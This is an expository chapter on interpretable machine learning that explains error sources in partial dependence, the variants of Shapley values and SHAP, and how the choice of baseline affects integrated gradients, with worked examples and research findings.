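A scientist usually plots such a curve to learn about the world. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (2023), Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a researcher who trains a random forest on 918 heart disease records. The predicted risk rises with age and has a small bump around 55. She wants to know whether actual risk has the same bump.

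The plotted curve can be treated as an estimate of the partial dependence curve of the true function, which maps each input x to the average outcome E[Y | X = x]. Three kinds of error can make the two curves differ: the learning algorithm may be wrong on average (bias), it produces a different model from each training sample (variance), and the analyst averages over a limited number of records (Monte Carlo error).

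Their first theorem states that if the models the algorithm produces are unbiased, meaning correct on average at every input, their partial dependence curves are unbiased too. The proof only exchanges the order of two averages, one over possible models and one over records. Molnar (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls the models' lack of bias a strong assumption. It is especially hard to justify for dependent features, because it has to hold at every query point, including those where no data constrain the model.

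The target may not exist there. In the door data, the input (1,0) never occurs, so its average outcome is undefined and the process has no marginal partial dependence curve to estimate. The four curves in the table accurately describe only the four models. With conditional sampling, the target exists and runs from 0 to 1, because the door is always open when the first sensor reads 1. This reflects an association, which would hold even if the first sensor merely copied the second.

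### Confidence bands

If the question is about one fixed model, only the Monte Carlo error matters. The analyst can estimate it from the spread of the ICE curves at each v, as for any other average. A confidence band based on this error alone can be very narrow and still miss the true relationship in the process that generated the data, because training on another sample might have produced quite a different curve.

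To include this source of error, Molnar and colleagues train m models on different subsets of the data, compute a curve for each on the records left out, and average the curves. The estimated variance of the average at v is

(1/m + c) × (1/(m − 1)) Σ_d (PD_d(v) − mean of the m curves)²,

and the band extends from the average by the usual multiple of its square root, taken from the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With a fresh dataset for each model, c is 0. In practice, the subsets overlap, which makes the models more alike than independent ones would be. The researchers therefore use a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, in which c is the number of test records divided by the number of training records. With 15 models and 63.2% of the records used for training, c is about 0.58, and the band becomes roughly three times as wide.

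They tested the bands on simulated data, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. Without the correction, nominal 95% bands contained the correct value only 33% to 59% of the time, depending on the model and how they drew the subsets. With the correction, the bands contained it 80% to 98% of the time. Training more than about 20 models did not help, because the bands kept narrowing even though the data contained no more information.

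The "correct value" in this test was the average curve over all models the algorithm might produce, not the curve of the true function. The bands account for variance but not bias. If every forest extrapolates wrongly in the same direction, we should expect a narrow band around the wrong curve.

### Evaluations from 2026

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, extend this analysis to ALE and compare both methods in simulations with a known true function. In one setting, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 and the outcome depends on x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2. They train boosted trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, and spline models, which add up smooth functions of single features and of pairs of features.

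With 10,000 records and well-tuned boosted trees, the partial dependence curve for x1 had a mean squared error of 0.180, or a typical error of about 0.4 on a true curve that rises by 1 for each unit of x1. Almost all of this error was bias. The ALE curve, measured against its own true version, had a mean squared error of 0.005. For the spline model, which has the right form to continue the pattern outside the data, the partial dependence curve's mean squared error was 0.002. These figures are consistent with Apley's explanation that the error comes from how a model extrapolates.

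The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) therefore recommends partial dependence and ICE for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones. This is sound advice about extrapolation, but opposite effects can still cancel in the average when inputs are independent.

ALE also needs more data than partial dependence. With N records and K intervals, the sampling variance of a partial dependence curve is proportional to 1/N, while that of an ALE curve is roughly proportional to K/N. Heiß and colleagues used 100 grid points, so a held-out set of 250 records left only two or three per interval. With overfitted boosted trees, the total variance of the ALE curve for x2 was 0.10 on the training data but 0.60 on the held-out set. The variance of the partial dependence curve barely changed, from 0.23 to 0.24.

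Practitioners disagree about whether to compute these curves on training or held-out data. Held-out data are preferable in theory, but the simulations showed no appreciable bias from using the training data, even for overfitted models, so the larger training sample was usually the better choice. Cross-validation often did best. It trains five models, computes a curve for each on the fifth of the data left out of its training, and averages the five curves. The average describes what the learning algorithm tends to produce, so it is more useful to a scientist than to someone auditing one particular model. The simulations covered only a few features and two types of model, and the records for the curves always came from the same distribution as the training data. Heiß and colleagues leave the case of differing distributions to future work.

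## Shapley values: dividing a prediction among features

Permutation importance and partial dependence summarise a model over a dataset, whereas Shapley values start with a single prediction and divide it among the features. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to share a team's earnings among its members. Suppose Ann would earn 40 alone, Ben would earn 20 alone, and together they earn 100. If Ann joins first, she brings in 40 and Ben adds 60. If Ben joins first, he brings in 20 and Ann adds 80. The Shapley value is a person's average contribution over all orders of joining, so Ann gets 60 and Ben gets 40.

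To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings. *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a widely used method based on this idea.

### The formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are "present". With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

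φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- The scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features). This is called efficiency.
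- Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score (symmetry).
- A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero (dummy).
- If one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two (additivity).

Lundberg and Lee grouped six existing explanation methods into one class and showed that only one solution in the class has a set of desirable properties like these. Much of the method's appeal comes from this uniqueness. But additivity is harder to justify than the other axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning here, and that without this axiom the total can be divided in other ways.

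The axioms determine how to divide v among the features, but not how to compute v from the model f when some features are absent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that researchers have computed v in different ways that give very different scores. The scores from each method can be called "the" Shapley values, so we can't use the uniqueness result to choose between the methods.

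### Three meanings of "absent"

Let x be the input to explain. The three usual definitions of v(S) keep the values of x for the features in S and replace the other values in one of the ways already introduced.

1. **Single baseline.** Take the absent features from one fixed input b, and run the model once: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest).
2. **Marginal sampling.** Take the absent features from each record z in the reference data, which SHAP users call the background data: v(S) = average of f(x_S, z_rest).
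3. **Conditional sampling.** Average only over records that agree with x on the features in S: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The marginal scores are the average of the single-baseline scores obtained by using each background record as the baseline. Much of the literature calls marginal sampling "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional sampling "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the thin region of input space where the data lie, so the term means much the same as "support" does here.

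### The door models at (1,1)

Take the two door sensors again, with the records (0,0) and (1,1) equally common, and explain the output at (1,1) under f = x1. The four values of v are:

| Features present | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. Marginal sampling keeps x2 = 1 and draws x1 from all records, so the model returns 0 and 1 equally often. Conditional sampling uses only the records with x2 = 1, all of which also have x1 = 1.

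If x1 joins first, it raises v from 1/2 to 1 and x2 then adds nothing, under either kind of sampling. If x2 joins first, marginal sampling gives it nothing, and x1 adds 1/2 afterwards. Under conditional sampling, x2 adds 1/2 and leaves nothing for x1. Averaging the two orders gives (1/2, 0) for marginal sampling and (1/4, 1/4) for conditional sampling. The same steps for the other models give these scores for x1 and x2:

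| Model | Baseline (0,0) | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | (1, 0) | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| f = x2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| f = x1 AND x2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| f = x1 OR x2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

Conditional sampling evaluates the models only at (0,0) and (1,1), where all four agree, so it gives all four the same Shapley values. It credits x2 with 1/4 even for f = x1, which ignores x2.

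Marginal sampling distinguishes f = x1 from f = x2, but it gives AND and OR the same scores at (1,1), even though AND outputs 1 only when both readings are 1 and OR outputs 1 when either is. At (1,0), which occurs when the second sensor sticks, the scores differ and are (0, −1/2) under AND and (1/2, 0) under OR.

"Marginal" can still mean more than one calculation. The calculation above takes the values of all absent features from the same record. An earlier method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws each absent feature's value separately, so when both are absent, the model also receives (1,0) and (0,1). The average output with no features present is then 1/4 for AND and 3/4 for OR, and the scores become (3/8, 3/8) for AND and (1/8, 1/8) for OR.

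### Should an ignored feature get credit?

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum use the calculation for f = x1 to argue against conditional sampling. They treat the numbers fed into the algorithm, not the person's true features, as the causes. To find the effect of one number, we set it by intervention and leave the others with their usual joint distribution, which is marginal sampling. If we observed the number instead, as in conditional sampling, we would also learn something about the other inputs, and their effects would be mixed into its score.

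Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and approximated them by marginal sampling, assuming that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP should use marginal sampling by definition rather than as an approximation, and that attempts to improve the software by estimating the conditional expectation better were a mistake.

They also ran experiments, but these add little to the argument. For linear models, they took coefficient × (value − mean) as the correct score, and marginal sampling came closer to it than conditional sampling on both simulated and smartphone sensor data. But that formula is what marginal sampling computes for a linear model, so anyone who prefers conditional sampling would reject it as the correct score.

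Sundararajan and Najmi also object to crediting features that a model doesn't use. They fitted a sparse linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. Seven of the ten features had a coefficient of zero, yet conditional sampling gave all seven non-zero scores. They warn that in a fairness audit, such a score could make a model seem sensitive to a feature it never uses.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, use a fairness audit to argue the opposite. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but the conditional scores of the two networks were similar. Other features can stand in for sex, so a network can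 stop using sex directly and still be biased.

The marginal score of zero is consistent with a network that no longer responds when someone changes only the entry for sex. The conditional score reflects how the network's predictions differ between people of different sexes, who also differ in features correlated with sex. An auditor looking for discrimination through proxies needs the conditional score, but it is not evidence that the network uses the entry for sex. The conditional score credits an unused feature in both the diabetes and the census examples, and whether that is a fault depends on the auditor's question.

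Sundararajan and Najmi also raised an objection about symmetry. Suppose f = x1 + x2, each feature is independently 1 or 2, and x1 equals 2 more often than x2 does. At (2,2) the two features get different scores although the model treats them alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that the scores should differ, because they explain why the output differs from the average, and the value further from its own average contributes more to that difference.

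### Querying the model away from the data

Frye and colleagues also object that marginal sampling combines values from different records into inputs the model was never trained on. They tested how much this matters for an outlier detector, where the correct explanation was known. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In a normal record, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of records that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. The detector classified every record correctly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five largest scores.

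With marginal sampling, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Far fewer failed with conditional sampling. Marginal sampling does worse because a background record often has the opposite hidden value to the record being explained. Mixing the two produces a record with contradictory readings, which the detector flags as an outlier whether or not the five odd features are present. Frye and colleagues could sample exactly from the conditional distributions because they had written the formulas that generated the data.

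Kumar and colleagues note that the problem is unavoidable if an analyst adds the product x3 = x1·x2 as a third feature, because marginal sampling almost always produces records that break this equation. They also describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real records but behave differently on the mixed records that SHAP feeds them, so that the explanations look fair.

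Kumar and colleagues don't recommend conditional sampling either, and call the choice a catch-22. An exact calculation needs a separate conditional distribution for each of the 2^d sets of features, and the data are usually too sparse to estimate them. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if one uses only matching records, and every value in a record is unique in the dataset, fixing any single feature leaves only that record. Whichever feature joins first then gets all the credit, and all features end up with the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to continuous data is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar records avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the records have to be.

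Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose the door has a third sensor that always agrees with the other two. The original sensors' scores fall from 1/4 to 1/6 each, and the third also gets 1/6, even if the model never reads it. The second and third sensors together get 1/3, so adding the scores of duplicates doesn't recover the second sensor's original 1/4. Under marginal sampling, an unread sensor gets zero and doesn't change the other scores. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different scores, depending on whether they count a proxy as a separate feature.

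Preprocessing the data differently can also change the scores. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that even subtle choices can change them significantly, and that someone could use such choices to hide the importance of a protected feature with little effect on the predictions.

### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg, reply to Kumar and colleagues that having two kinds of Shapley value is not a critical flaw, because they answer different questions. Marginal sampling suits someone studying a particular model, and conditional sampling suits someone studying the process that generated the data. They ran an experiment for each case.

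In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the platform LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was predictable, because changing a feature to its mean in a logistic regression shifts the log odds by exactly the feature's marginal score. The experiment shows that marginal scores work for changing entries in the model one at a time, but a real applicant who takes a better-paid job will probably change several entries at once.

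The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random, summed their activity, added some noise, and used the result as each patient's simulated response to a drug. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one feature from a correlated group. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because conditional scores spread credit across the whole correlated group, including genes the lasso left out.

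But marginal scores worked about as well with an elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated features. This approach took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities needed for the conditional scores took six hours.

Frye and colleagues further support reading conditional scores as facts about the data. As a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional v(S) approaches the probability of the outcome given only the features in S. The scores then measure how well each feature predicts the outcome, whatever the model's internal workings. In data on drug use with ten yes-or-no features, conditional scores for one random forest closely matched the scores from training a new forest on each of the 1,024 sets of features.

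Choosing between the two scores by purpose settles most of the dispute, but either score can still mislead. A bank that wants to explain its own model should use marginal sampling, but its explanations may still depend on how the model extrapolates to impossible applicants. Conditional sampling avoids impossible inputs, but it can't show which door sensor the alarm depends on.

### How SHAP software uses background data

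KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, follows these steps:

1. Take K background records, usually from the training data.
2. For a set S, keep the values of x on S, fill in the rest from each background record in turn, and average the K outputs to get v(S).
3. Repeat for other sets. With many features, the software samples some of the 2^d sets instead of running them all.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression to the values of v. With the right weights, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

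With ten features and K = 100 background records, explaining one prediction can take 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 query points, so people keep K small. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the official SHAP tutorials widely use 100 records. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also uses 100, drawn from a training set of 47,144 sentences, to explain up to 2,000 other sentences.

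TreeSHAP, a faster version for tree-based models, originally estimated conditional expectations from the share of training records in each leaf of a tree, without a background sample. Kumar and colleagues class it as a conditional method, but Frye and colleagues found that its scores roughly tracked the marginal ones. Later versions of the software offer marginal sampling for trees too.

The background matters in two ways. First, it sets the comparison. For a linear model, the marginal score is

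φ_i = β_i (x_i − μ_i),

where β_i is the coefficient and μ_i is the feature's mean in the background data. Suppose a stroke model adds 0.01 to a risk score per year of age, and the patient is 60. Against a background with a mean age of 45, age scores +0.15. Against residents of a nursing home with a mean age of 80, it scores −0.20. Neither number is an error, but a report that gives one of them without its background is incomplete. Second, a background of only 100 records brings sampling variability.

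### How far the scores move

Hwang and colleagues measured the second effect by keeping the trained model and the input fixed and comparing explanations from five runs, each with a different set of 100 background records. On a credit dataset with 45,000 borrowers and ten features, they explained a neural network's predictions for 9,000 of them. Pairs of runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. For 67.7% of the borrowers, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. The software could cover every subset of the ten features, so the disagreement probably came from the background records.

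The scores themselves had changed little, but many were so close together that small shifts reordered the features. This matters because people usually see the explanation as a ranked list. On two smaller datasets, the same type of network was much more stable, with the top feature differing in only 4.4% and 5.9% of comparisons.

Using more background records makes the ranking of features more stable. On the large credit dataset, the set of the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 records and in 19% with 1,600. A better method of choosing 100 representative records reduced disagreement about the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0%.

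Another popular remedy is to summarise the training data with k-means, which replaces groups of similar records with their centres. The centres need not be real records, and they define a different background distribution. Hwang and colleagues found that repeated runs agreed with each other much better when they used k-means, but gave different answers from the full training set. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed from those computed with the full set in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly chosen records, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

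In their most striking example, a network gave a loan applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. The main reasons were the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another. This case was unusually bad, since the median applicant in that dataset had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four of five runs. The results were also noisier because, with 16 features, the software sampled only some of the sets.

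Conditional sampling didn't remove the instability either. On a small diabetes dataset, two runs ranked different features first in 5% to 6% of comparisons, compared with 7% to 9% for marginal sampling. The two estimators also differed in other settings, so the gap may not come from the conditioning.

Other recent evidence is more reassuring, but only about averages and the choice of population. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), which models a cement substitute made from slag, varied the background from 50 to 200 records and found very similar average scores and rankings. Averaging over many predictions cancels much of the sampling noise, so explanations of single predictions could still be unstable. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice between the training set and the full dataset has a negligible effect as long as their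 distributions are aligned. Even so, a sample of 100 from the right population can still be too small.

For time series, *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) changed the background ten times for one test sample from each of four datasets. Of the methods compared, KernelSHAP was the most sensitive to these changes, while scoring groups of related features over stretches of time gave more stable results. One sample per dataset is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because features scored together can't swap places in a ranking.

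A change in one part of the data can also alter explanations elsewhere. *VARSHAP* (2025) changed how the features related to the outcome in one group of records, then explained the prediction for a point far from that group. One feature's score rose and the other's turned from positive to negative. But the model had also been retrained on the new data, so the background may not have caused the whole change.

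### From single scores to a global ranking

Analysts usually rank features for the whole model by averaging the absolute values of their scores over many records, because signed scores tend to cancel. Under f = x1, for example, the score of x1 is +1/2 at (1,1) and −1/2 at (0,0). These scores average to zero, while their absolute values average to 1/2.

Taking absolute values prevents opposite effects from cancelling out, as they can in partial dependence. In the electricity example, temperature would rank high, but the ranking wouldn't show that its winter and summer effects go in opposite directions, or that there are two seasons.

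Ranking features by their mean absolute Shapley value also mixes up how large an effect is with how often it occurs. Suppose a rare blood disorder adds 0.5 to the predicted stroke risk of the 1% of patients who have it and scores almost zero for everyone else. Its mean absolute value is about 0.005. A feature that shifts every patient's risk up or down by 0.01 ranks twice as high, although that shift is too small to matter clinically. The global ranking is therefore badly misleading for patients with the disorder. It also changes with the share of such patients in the dataset, even if the model and every individual score stay the same.

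Absolute scores don't show whether a feature makes the predictions better or worse, so Frye and colleagues average the signed scores for each record's correct class. These averages add up to the model's accuracy minus a term for the balance of classes. Marginal sampling can also make these averages misleading. They describe an example in which sicker patients get more intensive treatment and are also more likely to die. Marginal sampling gave too much weight to rare combinations such as mild illness with intensive treatment, so the treatment got a negative score, as if it reduced the model's accuracy, whereas its score with conditional sampling was positive.

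A feature can even get an average absolute score of zero when the model depends on it everywhere. This happens to x1 in a fifth door model, f = x1 + 2·x2 − 2·x1·x2. The model returns 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), so it fits the data perfectly, but it returns 1 at (1,0) and 2 at (0,1). Changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if x2 is 0 and lowers it by 1 if x2 is 1.

Under marginal sampling at (1,1), x1 adds 1/2 if it joins first and −1/2 if it joins second, so its score is zero. The same happens at (0,0). The average absolute scores are (0, 1/2), the same as for f = x2, so an analyst would conclude that x1 is safe to discard. If she then fixed x1 at 0 and kept the model, it would return 2 instead of 1 every time the door opened. Shuffling x1 gives a permutation importance of 1/2, which would have shown her that the model relies on x1.

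## Integrated gradients: adding up gradients from a baseline to the input

Integrated gradients moves all features together, in small steps, from a baseline to the input, and adds up how much each feature changes the output along the way. Shapley values instead switch features on one at a time. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method needs a model with gradients, so it works for neural networks but not for decision trees.

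### Why one gradient is not enough

The simplest gradient-based score is the gradient at the input itself, often multiplied by the feature's value. This fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z), a common building block of neural networks, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, as if x didn't matter, although the output would drop to 0 if x were 0.

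This levelling off, known as saturation, is common in image classifiers. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee gradually brightened a photograph from black to full brightness and recorded a network's output for the correct class. The output rose steeply at first and then hardly changed, so the gradient at full brightness did not reflect most of the rise.

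Integrated gradients covers the whole route. For an input x and a baseline b, the score of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the feature's average gradient along the straight line between them, so the score is the distance the feature moves times its average gradient.

In the example with b = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2 and x moves by 2, so the score is 1. With b = 1.5, the whole line lies on the flat part, so the score is 0. Both scores are correct, because the output at 2 is 1 higher than at 0 and the same as at 1.5.

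In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline b and a number of steps m.
2. Compute the gradient at the points b + (k/m)(x − b), for k = 1, ..., m.
3. Average the m gradients of each feature and multiply by x_i − b_i.

In the example with b = 0, a single step uses only the gradient at the input and gives 0, five steps give 0.8, and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

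### What the axioms guarantee

The most important property of the method is completeness, the counterpart of efficiency for Shapley values:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(b).

Completeness holds because the small changes in output along the path add up to the total change. It puts the scores in the same units as the output, so a score of 0.2 accounts for a change of 0.2 in the output. It also provides a check on the calculation. If the sum of the scores is far from f(x) − f(b), the calculation needs more steps.

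The method has several other properties:

- If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. This follows from completeness, and the plain gradient violates it at x = 2.
- Shapley's dummy and additivity axioms hold too, the latter also for weighted sums of models. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that this is useful for ensembles, in which several models vote.
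- Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently they compute it. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance.

The four door models agree only on the inputs that occur, so implementation invariance does not apply to them, and integrated gradients gives them different scores.

Any smooth path from b to x, not just the straight line, gives scores that satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from economics showing that only these path methods have all the properties above. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values.

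Averages over several paths can meet this condition too, and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline is such an average. The two methods can disagree. For example, with f = min(x1, x2), the baseline (0,0) and the input (1,3), x1 is always the smaller value along the straight line, so integrated gradients gives x1 the whole change of 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Researchers also apply variants of integrated gradients to a network's internal connections, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that these variants need not satisfy the original axioms.

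### A baseline in place of a dataset

Integrated gradients needs no dataset to explain one prediction. The baseline replaces the reference data, and the query points lie along the line from the baseline to the input. The method involves no random sampling, so a second run gives the same scores. But the scores depend on a single baseline chosen by the analyst, and the axioms don't help with that choice because they hold for every baseline.

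Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself. They also want the baseline to carry no signal, like a black image. Otherwise, someone could slightly alter a photo of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero and use it as the baseline. The explanation of an elephant photo would then contain traces of the microscope.

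The door models show how much depends on this choice. Gradients require a function that is also defined between 0 and 1, so we write AND as x1·x2 and OR as x1 + x2 − x1·x2. Each pair gives the scores of x1 and x2 at the input (1,1):

| Model | Baseline (0,0) | Baseline (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| f = x2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| x1·x2 (AND) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) |
| x1 + x2 − x1·x2 (OR) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |

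Both readings equal α along the line from (0,0). The gradient of x1·x2 with respect to x1 is x2, which rises from 0 to 1. For OR, the gradient is 1 − x2, which falls from 1 to 0. Both gradients average 1/2, so integrated gradients with baseline (0,0) can't distinguish the two models.

With (0,1) as the baseline and (1,1) as the input, only x1 changes, so by completeness its attribution is the entire change f(1,1) − f(0,1). This is 1 for AND and 0 for OR. The attributions differ because they depend on the model's output at (0,1), an input that never occurs in the data.

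Even with a realistic baseline, integrated gradients uses gradients at inputs that can't occur in the data. For example, the function x1²·x2 gives the same outputs as AND at all four combinations of readings. With (0,0) as the baseline, its gradients along the path are 2α² and α², so its scores are (2/3, 1/3), while the scores for AND are (1/2, 1/2). The two functions differ only at inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), which the sensors can't send.

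### Black pixels and other baselines

The factor x_i − b_i means that a feature gets no credit if it has the same value in the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero. In one of Sturmfels and colleagues' examples, a network correctly recognised a killer whale, but the explanation did not highlight the black parts of its body. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives a score of zero to pixels of that colour.

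A zero in a medical record can be far from neutral. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but an all-zero baseline would give blood sugar a score of zero in explaining why the model predicts that the patient is at high risk.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives for images:

- **The most distant image** sets every pixel to the allowed value furthest from its actual one. No pixel loses credit for its colour, but the baseline retains a lot of information about the photo, somewhat like a negative.
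- **A blurred copy** removes detail in a way that seems natural to people. But pixels that resemble their neighbours change little when blurred, so the scores favour edges and fine texture.
- **Random noise** favours no colour. Some pixels will match the baseline by chance and lose their credit, which averaging over many noise images can correct.

Choosing the baseline that best highlights the object can mislead, because the network may rely on something else in the image. Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrated this by altering images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the answer. A network trained on these images relied heavily on the corner, which they confirmed by removing it. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced a more convincing picture of the digit than a correct explanation did.

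### Expected gradients

Instead of one baseline, we can average over many inputs from a dataset. Erion and colleagues call this expected gradients in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019):

EG_i(x) = average over b and α of (x_i − b_i) × ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)),

where b is a random record from the reference data and α is a random number between 0 and 1. In practice, the software draws a few hundred such pairs and averages the results. Completeness now takes the form

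Σ_i EG_i(x) = f(x) − average of f(b).

For the door data, half of the baselines are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The (1,1) baselines contribute nothing to the explanation of (1,1), so the scores are half those in the first column of the table: (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2), and (1/4, 1/4) for both AND and OR. These equal the Shapley values under marginal sampling.

Expected gradients solves the problem of black pixels, because few records are black in the same place, but it brings back sampling noise and the choice of reference data. Sturmfels and colleagues found that it needed more samples to reach a stable total than a single baseline did. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. This is plausible, since a patch of sky differs from whatever a random photo has in the same position.

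To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the highest-scoring pixels, and measured how quickly the output for the correct class fell. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others. But the blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, so a test can favour a baseline that represents missing pixels in the same way. The altered images also lie outside the training distribution, which may partly explain a fall in the output. They did not name a best baseline.

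### Newer proposals for the baseline

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) defines a neutral input as one on the network's decision boundary, where no single class scores highest, rather than one that looks empty to people. The paper's algorithm searches for points on the boundary, then picks one as the baseline for each input.

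This gives the contrast a clear meaning, but the example of the elephant and the microscope still applies, because an input on the boundary can be full of irrelevant content. Different inputs also get different baselines, which makes their scores harder to pool. So far the algorithm has been tested only on synthetic data.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the baseline as defining the question that the explanation answers. A forecaster might compare today's weather with the average for the date, with a reference forecast, or with another run of the same forecast, and each comparison needs a different baseline. The overall mean of all variables is a common default, but when there are many variables, that mean state may never occur.

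*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how much the choice matters for 500 ImageNet photographs. It used DiffID, a score based on inserting and deleting the highest-ranked pixels, where higher is better.

| Method | All-zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
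| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline nearly doubled the score of the original method. With a blurred baseline, it beat the guided version and scored within 0.01 of the new spectral method. Much of a new method's apparent advantage can therefore come from comparing it with integrated gradients on an all-zero baseline. Pixel tests have the weaknesses already described, so the ranking is less informative than the size of these shifts.

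### Other paths

The midpoint between a photo and a black image is a darker photo, which a camera might have taken. Expected gradients interpolates between two photos, so the midpoint is a double exposure, which hardly any training set contains. Sundararajan and colleagues shared the objection that Shapley values rely on unrealistic inputs, but Sturmfels and colleagues accept that interpolated images have the same problem.

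Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish the total attribution, which depends only on the path's two end points, from its division among the features, which depends on every point between them. Where the path leaves the data's support, the gradients come from extrapolation. Completeness still holds, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual scores reflect the model's behaviour on realistic inputs.

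For example, suppose we go from (0,0) to (1,1) in the AND model by raising x1 first and then x2. Raising x1 has no effect while x2 is 0, so x2 gets the entire change and the scores are (0, 1). In the opposite order they are (1, 0), and along the straight line they are (1/2, 1/2). Each pair of scores adds up to 1.

Several methods choose a path other than the straight line. The straight line brings in all pixels at the same rate, whereas *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) brings in the least important ones first. In its example photo of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot. Sarpong and Commey point out that the guided path keeps completeness but no longer guarantees equal scores for symmetric features.

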